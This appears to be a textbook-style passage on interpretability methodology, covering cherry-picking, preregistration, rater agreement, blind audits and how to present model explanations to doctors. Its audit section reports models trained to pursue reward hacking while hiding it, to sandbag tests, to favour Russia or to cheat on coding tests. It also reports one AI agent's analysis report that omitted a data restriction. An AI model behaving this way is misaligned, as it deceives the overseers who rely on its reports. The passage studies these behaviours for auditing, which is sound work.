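Suppose an analyst examines 400 features and only 20 make sense. A page showing five of those 20 will look very convincing, but a reader can't tell from it what the other 395 were like. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that cherry-picked results are not enough to show that anyone understands a neuron.

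The remedy is to draw the examples at random. Before looking, the designer writes down the random seed and how many features to show, then shows every feature drawn. If the designer draws 20 of these 400 features, about one of the 20 should make sense.

Cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards from the quality of the explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that name a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan, or that a different postcode would have. A bank that fears accusations of discrimination will prefer to mention income. The paper found that cherry-picking often affected quality scores less than changing the random seed did, and could even improve them. It recommends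 checking the explanations against a procedure that the bank has stated in full.

Someone can also rerun the analysis. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a program that reruns analyses from interpretability research, some of which was done by AI agents. One agent had tested a circuit by computing a correlation, but its report didn't mention that it used only the first 20 examples. The discrepancy came to light when the program followed the stated instructions and used the whole dataset.

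### Labellers who don't know what to expect

People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Suppose a designer tests the label "duties with a deadline" on new passages, and one of them reads "Please reply soon." If the designer can see whether this passage activated the feature, they will be inclined to count "soon" as a deadline only if it did, which raises the label's score either way.

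To prevent this, a colleague can mix passages that activate the feature with passages that don't, and hide the activations. People outside the project then mark the passages that contain a duty with a deadline, and the colleague compares their marks with the activations.

When labellers have to come up with a label themselves, they shouldn't know the designer's hypothesis. They should also receive some sets of passages with no intended pattern, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, so the designer can measure how often they see patterns that aren't there.

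### Trying analyses until one works

A researcher who tries enough analyses will usually find one that gives the result they want. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrates this in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* for behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other settings. Some showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could select three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

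Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, carried out a similar exercise with circuits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether a circuit could serve as such documentation. If it could, a second competent analyst should reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale tested this on the familiar John and Mary task in a small GPT-2 model, varying seven choices, including the metric and the way of overwriting activations, and using only settings from published software. Of the 15,840 resulting combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers carried out the task and how many components it involved.

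The most common statement, supported by 41.1% of the circuits, was that the work was spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, supported by 28.5%, was that a few components did the work, mainly in late layers. Two circuits picked at random supported different statements 73.2% of the time. Mahale had decided beforehand that even the most lenient standard would require 80% of the circuits to support the same statement.

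The 73.2% probably overstates how often two real analysts would disagree, because analysts tend to use popular settings instead of choosing evenly from all the defensible ones. Much of the disagreement also came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. But when Mahale compared circuits of the same size and ignored everything except the layers, the statements still differed in 27% of pairs. The study covers only one model and one task, but it is a good reason to ask, before accepting a single circuit diagram, what else the analyst tried.

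A log of every analysis, including the discarded ones, lets readers check the analysts' judgement. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes a table that gives each analysis a status. An analysis is "pre-registered" if the researchers fixed its thresholds before the run, and "exploratory" if they wrote the decision rule into the code but had not fixed a plan in advance. The table also includes disappointing results. A gain of 6.4 percentage points is marked "unclear" because it fell short of the 8.25-point threshold, and another result is marked "unscorable" because a basic check failed.

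*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a similar ledger, in which an unscorable prediction can never be changed to a pass or a failure. The researchers also trained networks from three further random seeds and have deliberately not looked at them, so that they can test later predictions on fresh data. Mahale's log can only be added to, and each dated entry records whether Mahale decided on the change before or after seeing the result it affected. With a log like this, a reader can tell whether a success was one of two attempts or one of forty, and correct for the number of tests.

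### Setting the bar before measuring

A designer can also rescue a failed interpretation by narrowing it. If "duties with a deadline" fails on school letters, the designer may change it to "duties with a deadline in legal texts". The narrower claim could well be true, but it needs a test on new legal texts, and the report should still mention the failure on school letters.

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a claim that misses a numerical bar set in advance cannot be "silently re-scoped" in this way. McCann trained a tiny language model with 104,448 parameters on strings of three kinds of brackets. At each position, the model outputs the bracket type, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. McCann then wrote a complete account of how the model does this and compared it with the original model and four others trained from different random seeds.

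| What the bar compares | Threshold | Original model | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the account and the model | Difference below 0.0001 | 0.000174, missed | Three of four passed |
| Weights | Error below 0.001 | 0, passed | 0.26 to 0.30, failed |
| Predicted and measured effects of changing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Above 0.999, passed | 0.52 to 0.69, failed |

(The last row combines two bars, which turned out to be the same measurement for the other four models.)

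McCann reported the miss on the original model as 1.74 times the threshold and traced most of it to the output for nesting depth. McCann points out that the passes on the original model meant almost nothing. McCann had built the account from the model's own weights, so the weights had to match. The predicted effects came from Integrated Gradients, which in this case had to equal the measured effects apart from small numerical errors. Designers should check that a wrong interpretation could fail a pass criterion when they set it, because otherwise the criterion isn't useful.

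McCann learned more from the other four models, which behaved almost exactly like the original but whose components the account predicted poorly. McCann concluded that the models do the same computation in internal coordinates that are rotated relative to one another. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model did worse on another than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, it worked nearly as well as on the model it was trained on.

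Because McCann thought of this explanation after seeing the failures, it needed a test on other models. Nine separately trained Pythia models, each with 70 million parameters, gave similar results. Without the 0.99 threshold, an analyst might have accepted a correlation of 0.6 as reasonable agreement and never looked for the rotation.

The bars still left McCann some freedom. McCann originally planned to predict the effects with a simpler gradient approximation, but its predictions were negatively correlated with the measurements for three of the five models. McCann then switched to Integrated Gradients, which could hardly fail on the original model. The paper explains the switch, so readers can discount the passes. But it also calls a change to the training method "the project's one deviation" from the plan, although it mentions at least three others. Such changes are easy to miscount without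 a running log.

### The case against preregistration

Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. It can make unwelcome results harder to hide. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study of the geometry of sparse autoencoder features, reported the opposite of what it had set out to show. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) registered a target for agreement between raters and reported that it was missed.

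Vaccaro's paper gives several arguments against preregistration, with replies. The arguments and replies come from research that treats AI agents as participants in behavioural experiments, so some apply less well to interpretability than others.

Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because the cost of recruiting people normally limits how many versions a researcher can try. Vaccaro's argument also applies to interpretability, where one analyst can run thousands of variants. Published code normally reproduces only the final version, and reviewers rarely have time to search for the versions that failed. This weakens a reply Horton and colleagues could make, that other people can cheaply rerun the experiment too.

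Another objection is that preregistration would discourage unplanned exploration, which leads to important discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a separate study. McCann's work supports her, since the rotation was an unplanned discovery in a project with fixed bars. Still, a designer who opens a set of 65,536 unlabelled features has no hypothesis to register yet. In interpretability, preregistration makes most sense once the designer has a label or circuit and wants other people to rely on it.

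Researchers can also cheat by exploring first and registering only the version that worked. Vaccaro wants them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A determined liar could still lie, but the lie would be on record. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* discloses that its researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on two of the tests when they registered their plan.

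A registered plan may also be an arbitrary choice among thousands. In that case, researchers can register a whole set of analyses and a rule for combining them, as Mahale did.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend preregistration for AI research but acknowledge that it can cause stress and lengthen projects. AI conferences and journals don't require it, so researchers who preregister may publish later than competitors who don't. In other fields, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that preregistration works, though part of the difference could arise if researchers tend to preregister certain kinds of studies.

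### When two analysts agree

A second analyst or team can repeat a judgement without seeing the first one's answers. For example, two analysts might separately judge whether each of 100 features is interpretable.

| | Second analyst: interpretable | Second analyst: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: interpretable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First analyst: not | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

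They agree on 80 features. But each of them calls 80% of the features interpretable, so if they had handed out these verdicts at random, they would both have said "interpretable" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both "not" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's κ, the kappa used earlier to compare a language model with psychologists, divides the analysts' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

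κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If the two analysts had agreed that 40 features were interpretable and 40 were not, they would still have agreed on 80, but agreement by chance would be only 50% and κ would be 0.6. Since κ depends on how common each verdict is, analysts should publish the full table as well. The table above shows, for example, that at least one analyst rejected 30 of the features but both rejected only 10, which is a poor result for anyone who wants to identify the uninterpretable ones.

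Overall figures can hide the same problem in real studies. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to study why language models predict human brain activity. GPT-4 sorted the features into five categories, such as semantic and syntactic. Two graduate students who were not among the paper's authors then checked 500 features, 100 from each category. The paper reports a κ of 0.81 overall, but only 0.58 for "other", the category for features with no consistent pattern. Agreement was therefore weakest on whether a feature had any clear meaning. Because "other" contained 8% of the features in one middle layer and 23% in a late one, the overall figure may overstate the reliability of the late layer's labels.

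It is also unclear whose agreement the 0.81 describes. GPT-4's categories match the human ones for 78.6% of features in the paper's table. GPT-4 and the humans each put a fifth of the features in each category, so chance agreement is 20% and κ is about 0.73, not 0.81. The 0.81 may describe how well the students agreed with each other, which would show that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that GPT-4 applied them as people would.

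Even perfect agreement (a κ of 1) wouldn't show that the labels were true. GPT-4 categorised each feature using the 20 words that activated it most, and people reading such a list can all agree on a misleading label, like "song titles" for BERT's neuron 221. Guo and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, relabel 200 features, and its labels agreed with GPT-4's at a κ of 0.84. They acknowledge that this can't rule out a shared bias between the models. People share biases too, and when participants picked the sentence that a reasoning step depended on, the majority's choice was often wrong.

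Low agreement means that either somebody is wrong or the question is too vague. High agreement is more informative when two teams use different texts or methods, because they are then less likely to make the same mistake.

### Audits with a known answer

Analysts' accuracy can be measured only if somebody already knows the answer. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other people investigate it without knowing what the behaviour is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes several such audits. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

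This shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%, and all four teams studied the same model. In another audit from 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that sending prompts and reading the answers was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

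Human teams can't repeat an audit once they have learned the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents audit the model from Marks and colleagues instead. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, which included subtly favouring Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training then taught them not to admit it.

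An agent built from Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

Because Sheshadri and colleagues knew the answer, they could also see where an investigation went wrong. In two cases, the agent had good evidence but misinterpreted it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more peppy as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described this change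 directly, but mistook it for flattery.

The success rates come from a generous test, in which the agent could make ten guesses about each model and a run succeeded if any one of them was right. A real auditor who made nine false accusations for every correct one would soon lose credibility. Measuring false alarms would require testing the agent on models with no planted faults, and even those might have other faults.

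We can also use a known success rate to estimate how much a clean result should reassure us about a new model. Suppose 10% of new models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a model that passes the audit still has a 4.5% chance of having one. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%. At that rate, the chance would be 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% before the audit.

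Nobody knows which rate applies to a model that may have developed a hidden behaviour during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, also says it is unclear whether the tools' benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

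Even the ranking of the tools may not carry over from one set of models to another. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. If a tool can't find planted behaviours in any of them, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a new model.

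## Presenting the explanation to the people who will use it

A well-tested interpretation must still be explained to people who weren't involved in the tests. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model estimates one patient's risk at 60%, compared with 10% for a typical patient. According to the designer's analysis, 26 of the extra 50 percentage points come from the fact that a colleague ordered a lactate test during the night. Lactate in the blood often rises in sepsis, but the model's input includes only the order for the test, not its result. Heart rate adds 10 points, temperature adds 6, and about thirty other features add the remaining 8.

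The designer now has to decide what to show on the doctor's screen. The doctor will treat whatever appears there as evidence and interpret it again, and the designer cannot control that interpretation.

### What to show, and to whom

Rizzo et al. judge an interface by how well the reader understands it, how deeply it answers the reader's question and how much of the model it covers. Pursuing one of these goals leaves the reader less time for the others. Rizzo et al. give sepsis as a case where doctors need an explanation that is quick to grasp but reliable. A doctor might need only one sentence, such as "This warning is mainly due to last night's order for a lactate test." An engineer who maintains the model would want every contribution and the baseline. The patient probably wants to know what happens next, which nobody can learn from these numbers.

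A designer can shorten an explanation by dropping the smallest contributions, and the doctor loses little without the thirty other features. But the doctor may still need to know about something that contributed nothing to the prediction. A doctor who reads "lactate test" will probably assume that the result was high and is likely to draw a false conclusion, so the designer should say briefly that the model doesn't use the result.

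A chart commits the designer to less than a sentence, which makes a claim that could be false, and leaves the reader more to work out. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched data scientists use charts from two popular explanation tools. Most mentioned some confusion about the numbers on the charts, which had no label to show what they measured. One noticed that the axes had different ranges and called this a "cardinal sin of visualization". Many others didn't notice, and misjudged how much each feature had contributed.

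The unit on a chart can also mislead readers. Charts of SHAP values often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. A contribution of 1 on this scale can raise a patient's risk from 10% to 23% or from 60% to 80%, so bars of equal length can represent an increase of 13 percentage points for one patient and 20 for another.

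The designer also has to show how uncertain the explanation is. Suppose the lactate order contributes 20 to 31 points, or 40% to 62% of the increase, depending on the baseline. The engineer can read that range off a chart. For the doctor, "roughly half of the increase" is accurate enough. The designer should present this range separately from any uncertainty about the 60% prediction itself, because an unreliable prediction can still be explained precisely.

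Some uncertainty can't be shown as a range on a chart. For example, a team may believe that a night-time test order affects the model's prediction because doctors order this test at night only for patients who worry them, without having ruled out other reasons. The team has to state in words that this explanation is a guess, or readers will take it for a finding.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help their readers comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME. The paper is also the source of the husky example, in which snow in the image made a classifier predict "wolf". In Rizzo et al.'s retelling, the classifier instead recognises huskies by the snow.

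Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

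| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again, and being asked the same questions twice suggests that something is wrong. Still, a second look seems unlikely to account for the whole rise from 12 to 25.

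The students also had to interpret what they saw. A highlighted patch of snow could mean that the classifier responds to snow or that it responds to anything pale in that part of the picture, and the second reading fits the classifier's behaviour better. Ribeiro and colleagues counted any mention of snow, background or something equivalent as correct, so we don't know how many students would have expected the classifier to label a husky on pale sand as a wolf.

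In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on its standard test but only 57.3% on websites collected separately, because its training texts contained clues, such as author names, that didn't carry over to other texts. The researchers removed many of those clues by hand from the second classifier's training texts, and it scored 88.6% on the standard test and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who went by the standard test would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning, usually picked the better one after seeing short explanations of the classifiers' predictions for a few texts.

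The participants did best when an algorithm had picked texts that together covered the most important words, rather than picking texts at random. The advice to draw examples at random still holds, because random examples show the reader how often an explanation makes sense, while chosen examples help the reader find faults quickly. The designer can use both, provided the reader knows the rule for choosing.

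### When readers miss the fault

A model's reliance on snow or author names is easy to catch, because any reader can see these features and knows that they shouldn't matter. *Interpreting Interpretability* tested faults that are harder to catch. Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, along with a tool for explaining it, and asked them about six problems that often come up in such work. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Careless handling of missing values can have the same effect. The charts then showed predicted income jumping at 38.

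Only four of the 11 found this suspicious, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion. One participant wasn't sure why 38 should matter so much, but decided that the explanation clearly showed that it did and that it "makes sense". Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Readers can reject snow as evidence of a wolf because they know what a wolf is. Nobody knows in advance that 38 is a suspicious age, so readers have to question the chart itself. The problem would be even harder to spot if the wolf classifier relied on a faint pattern left by one photographer's camera, because the highlighted pixels would be scattered over the picture and readers would have no name for what they had in common.

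The same researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the researchers found no difference in how reasonable participants thought the explanations were or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready.

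Neither part of that work included people without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools made anyone perform worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. One group worked with ordinary code and had to produce any explanations themselves, two groups had ready-made charts, and two had interactive dashboards. Those with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the first group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers had hoped that interactive features would make people think harder, but dashboard users also settled for inaccurate answers, and they reported more effort and lower usability.

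Their explanation is bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information stop at an answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old *Titanic* passenger who paid $52.55 survived, and someone asks what small change would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare to $10 would. Raising the age to 70 wouldn't, because this passenger travelled first class, but it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. A chart that shows age as important makes the wrong answer easy to reach and gives the reader no reason to keep looking.

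Some people in the group without a tool had explanations too, because their hints included code for importance scores and a link to a program that explains single predictions. The result therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless. These people had to work to get their explanations, and that work may have improved their answers. In the study's exploratory analysis, scepticism and low confidence tended to go with accurate answers.

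Showing people more of how a model works doesn't reliably help them. *Interpreting Interpretability* summarises a study in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings. People found it easier to predict the output of a model with few features, but neither change affected how willing they were to follow the model. Seeing too much of the model could overload people with information and lead them to follow it when it was wrong. People can therefore learn to predict a model without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

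Designers can't find out whether an explanation works just by asking readers how much they trust the model. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations didn't increase people's reported trust in any of the classifiers, and they lowered it for the most accurate one. Yet people accepted more of that classifier's predictions when they saw accurate explanations than when they saw none.

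### Conclusions the explanation doesn't support

A reader can also understand everything on the screen and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score. A bar chart showed how much each feature had contributed. A counterfactual gave the smallest set of changes that would have led to a better score. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

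Participants generally read each explanation correctly. But when a question went beyond what the explanation showed, they usually made up a rule that gave them an answer rather than concluding that they couldn't tell. Four of the nine assumed that the bars in the bar chart also showed how changing a feature would affect the score. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should raise them.

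An invented model shows why that doesn't follow. The score is 50 minus the square of the difference between an applicant's number of loans and four. An applicant with either one loan or seven scores 9 points less than someone with four. The bar chart shows −9 for both, but the applicant with one loan would score higher with another loan, and the applicant with seven would score higher with one fewer.

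All nine made a similar mistake with the ICE curves, judging a feature's importance from the size or shape of its curve. But a feature with a steep curve contributes nothing to the score if the applicant's value equals the baseline.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a term they adapt from software engineering. The explanation leaves out details for simplicity, but readers need them to know which conclusions are safe. Putting all three explanations on one screen didn't solve the problem. One participant who had wrongly read a ranking off the ICE curves saw that the bar chart seemed to match it, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance.

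The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, to correct such conclusions. A language model identifies what the reader wants to know and compares this with notes on what the current explanation is for, how it works and what it can't support. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the reader why and then offers one that can. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, computes the explanations, which makes them less likely to be invented.

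To test the chatbot, Xuan and colleagues divided 316 people into six groups. Three groups saw bar charts and three saw ICE curves. For each type, one group had only the explanation with a short note, one had a restricted chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no other explanation, and one had the full chatbot. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

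| Share of those six questions answered correctly | Bar chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had only the explanation got fewer than half of the ten questions right. Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%.

With the bar chart, the full chatbot made people better at telling which questions the explanation could answer, not just more willing to say "cannot tell". Accuracy on the other four questions, which the explanation did answer, rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. It should have fallen if people had only become more willing to say "cannot tell".

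People who used a chatbot spent six or seven minutes asking it questions, so practice could explain part of their gain over the groups that had no chatbot. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbots, because people used them for similar lengths of time. Pointing readers to an explanation that does answer the question therefore seems to help them remember that the first one didn't. In the nine interviews, Xuan and colleagues tried offering another explanation without pointing out the limits, and misunderstandings often persisted. They didn't test this approach outside the interviews.

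The test also asked about the same kinds of information as the chatbot's notes, which listed the mistakes people had made in the interviews. We don't know whether readers would recognise a new kind of unsupported conclusion, or remember the lesson a month later. Even straight after using the full chatbot, they missed more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer.

### Should an explanation be convincing?

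People who saw the bar chart with the restricted chatbot rated the explanation as less detailed than people who saw the chart alone. Both groups' charts showed the same kind of information, and those who knew the limits understood it better. A designer who chose the best-rated presentation might therefore drop the warnings that helped people most.

Researchers disagree about how much weight such reactions deserve. Rizzo et al. regard agreement with human intuition as desirable in an interpretation, but "a necessity" in the explanation that people eventually see. On this view, a designer shouldn't favour a hypothesis about the model because it appeals to people, but must present the result in a way that makes sense to them. Elsewhere in the paper they call plausibility important but "not indispensable", so "necessity" may be stronger than they intend. Jacovi and Goldberg stress the danger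 of an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, as when a judge believes a false account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend.

Jin et al. (not the Jin and colleagues who wrote *C²R*) take a stricter view, that plausibility shouldn't be a criterion at all. The argument is that people's expectations aren't evidence about the model, so rewarding explanations that match them can only mislead designers. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues describe explanations added to a finished model as "plausible" rather than accurate, and worry about giving them to people who have to reason about the model's outputs.

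The sepsis warning shows where these views differ. Suppose doctors find the sentence about the lactate order odd and rate it 3 out of 7 for how convincing it is. They rate the designer's other version, "This patient's fast heart rate and fever raise the risk of sepsis," 6 out of 7. The second version is true, but it covers only 16 of the 50 points.

Rizzo et al.'s position implies that the designer should keep the interpretation based on the lactate order, because it describes what the model does, and reword it until doctors can follow it. The designer might add that the model doesn't use the test result.

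Jacovi and Goldberg's argument shows how the popular version could do harm. A doctor who believes it will treat the warning as independent evidence from the patient's body, when about half of the increase reflects the suspicion of the colleague who ordered the test. A doctor who already knows that this colleague is worried will then count the same suspicion twice. Their work on social attribution also gives the designer a reason to check what doctors assume about the lactate sentence, including whether they think the result was high.

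On the strict view, the designer should stop collecting the ratings, choose the version that helps doctors understand the model or treat patients better, and leave the sentence unchanged even if it still sounds odd.

All three views reject the version about heart rate and fever as an account of why the model issued the warning. They differ on how to choose between two faithful versions, largely because "plausible" can mean either that people understand an explanation or that they believe it. A doctor can't use a sentence they don't understand, so Rizzo et al. are right to require that explanations be understandable. But a doctor who understands the sentence and still finds it strange may have noticed a real problem, since a model that largely repeats a colleague's suspicion may not be worth having. If the designer rewords the explanation until nobody objects, the hospital may never discuss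 that problem. The strict view therefore seems right about making explanations convincing, but not about making them clear.

### Testing a presentation on its readers

Designers can test a presentation by asking readers to predict what the model will do with new inputs, then comparing their predictions with those of readers who saw no explanation. Suppose 120 doctors study the same ten patients and the model's output for each, but only half of the doctors see explanations. Everyone then predicts, without help, whether the model will issue a warning for each of 20 new patients. The designer has chosen these patients so that the model is right about ten and wrong about ten. The results, invented for this example, are as follows.

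| Correct predictions of the model's output | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who saw no explanations | 85% | 20% |
| Doctors who saw explanations | 88% | 55% |

When the model is right, a doctor can predict its output by judging the patient, without knowing anything about the model. When the model is wrong, that strategy gives the wrong prediction. The explanations therefore improve scores by only 3 points for the ten patients the model gets right, but by 35 points for the ten it gets wrong. If the designer had drawn patients at random and the model had been right 90% of the time, the overall scores would have been 78.5% without explanations and 84.7% with them, a difference of about 6 points that is easy to miss in a small study.

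The evaluation should include several kinds of model error. If the lactate interpretation is right, the model will sometimes issue a warning for a healthy patient whose doctor ordered a lactate test as a routine precaution. Doctors who remember the explanation should predict that error. Without errors that have other causes, the evaluation would show only that doctors learned one rule.

It also helps to add a third group that sees explanations with the feature names shuffled, as in the survey of data scientists. If this group predicts the model's outputs as well as the group that saw the real explanations, the benefit came from spending more time on the cases, not from the content of the explanations. The third group is a control, like a random network in a test of an interpretation.

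The test should include questions that the explanation can't answer, as Xuan and colleagues recommend. For the sepsis warning, the designer could ask whether the patient's lactate was high, and offer "cannot tell" as an answer. Doctors who answer "yes" have drawn the conclusion the designer was trying to prevent.

Because people can learn to predict a model and still follow its mistakes, the designer should also show doctors the model's warnings and ask what they would do. If doctors who saw the explanations accept false warnings as often as those who didn't, the explanations taught them how the model behaves but not when to overrule it. That might be enough for an engineer but not for someone treating patients, so the participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation.

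A good result in the test with readers doesn't show that the interpretation is true. Suppose the designer had told doctors that the model issues more warnings at night, when it doesn't use the time. If most lactate orders happen at night, this false explanation would still help doctors predict many of the warnings. The test with readers comes after the tests on the model and can't replace them.

If doctors who saw the explanations do no better than those who didn't, the designer can try different wording, another format or more context, or leave the explanation out. Each new version needs new participants, because the first group have already learned something about how the model behaves.
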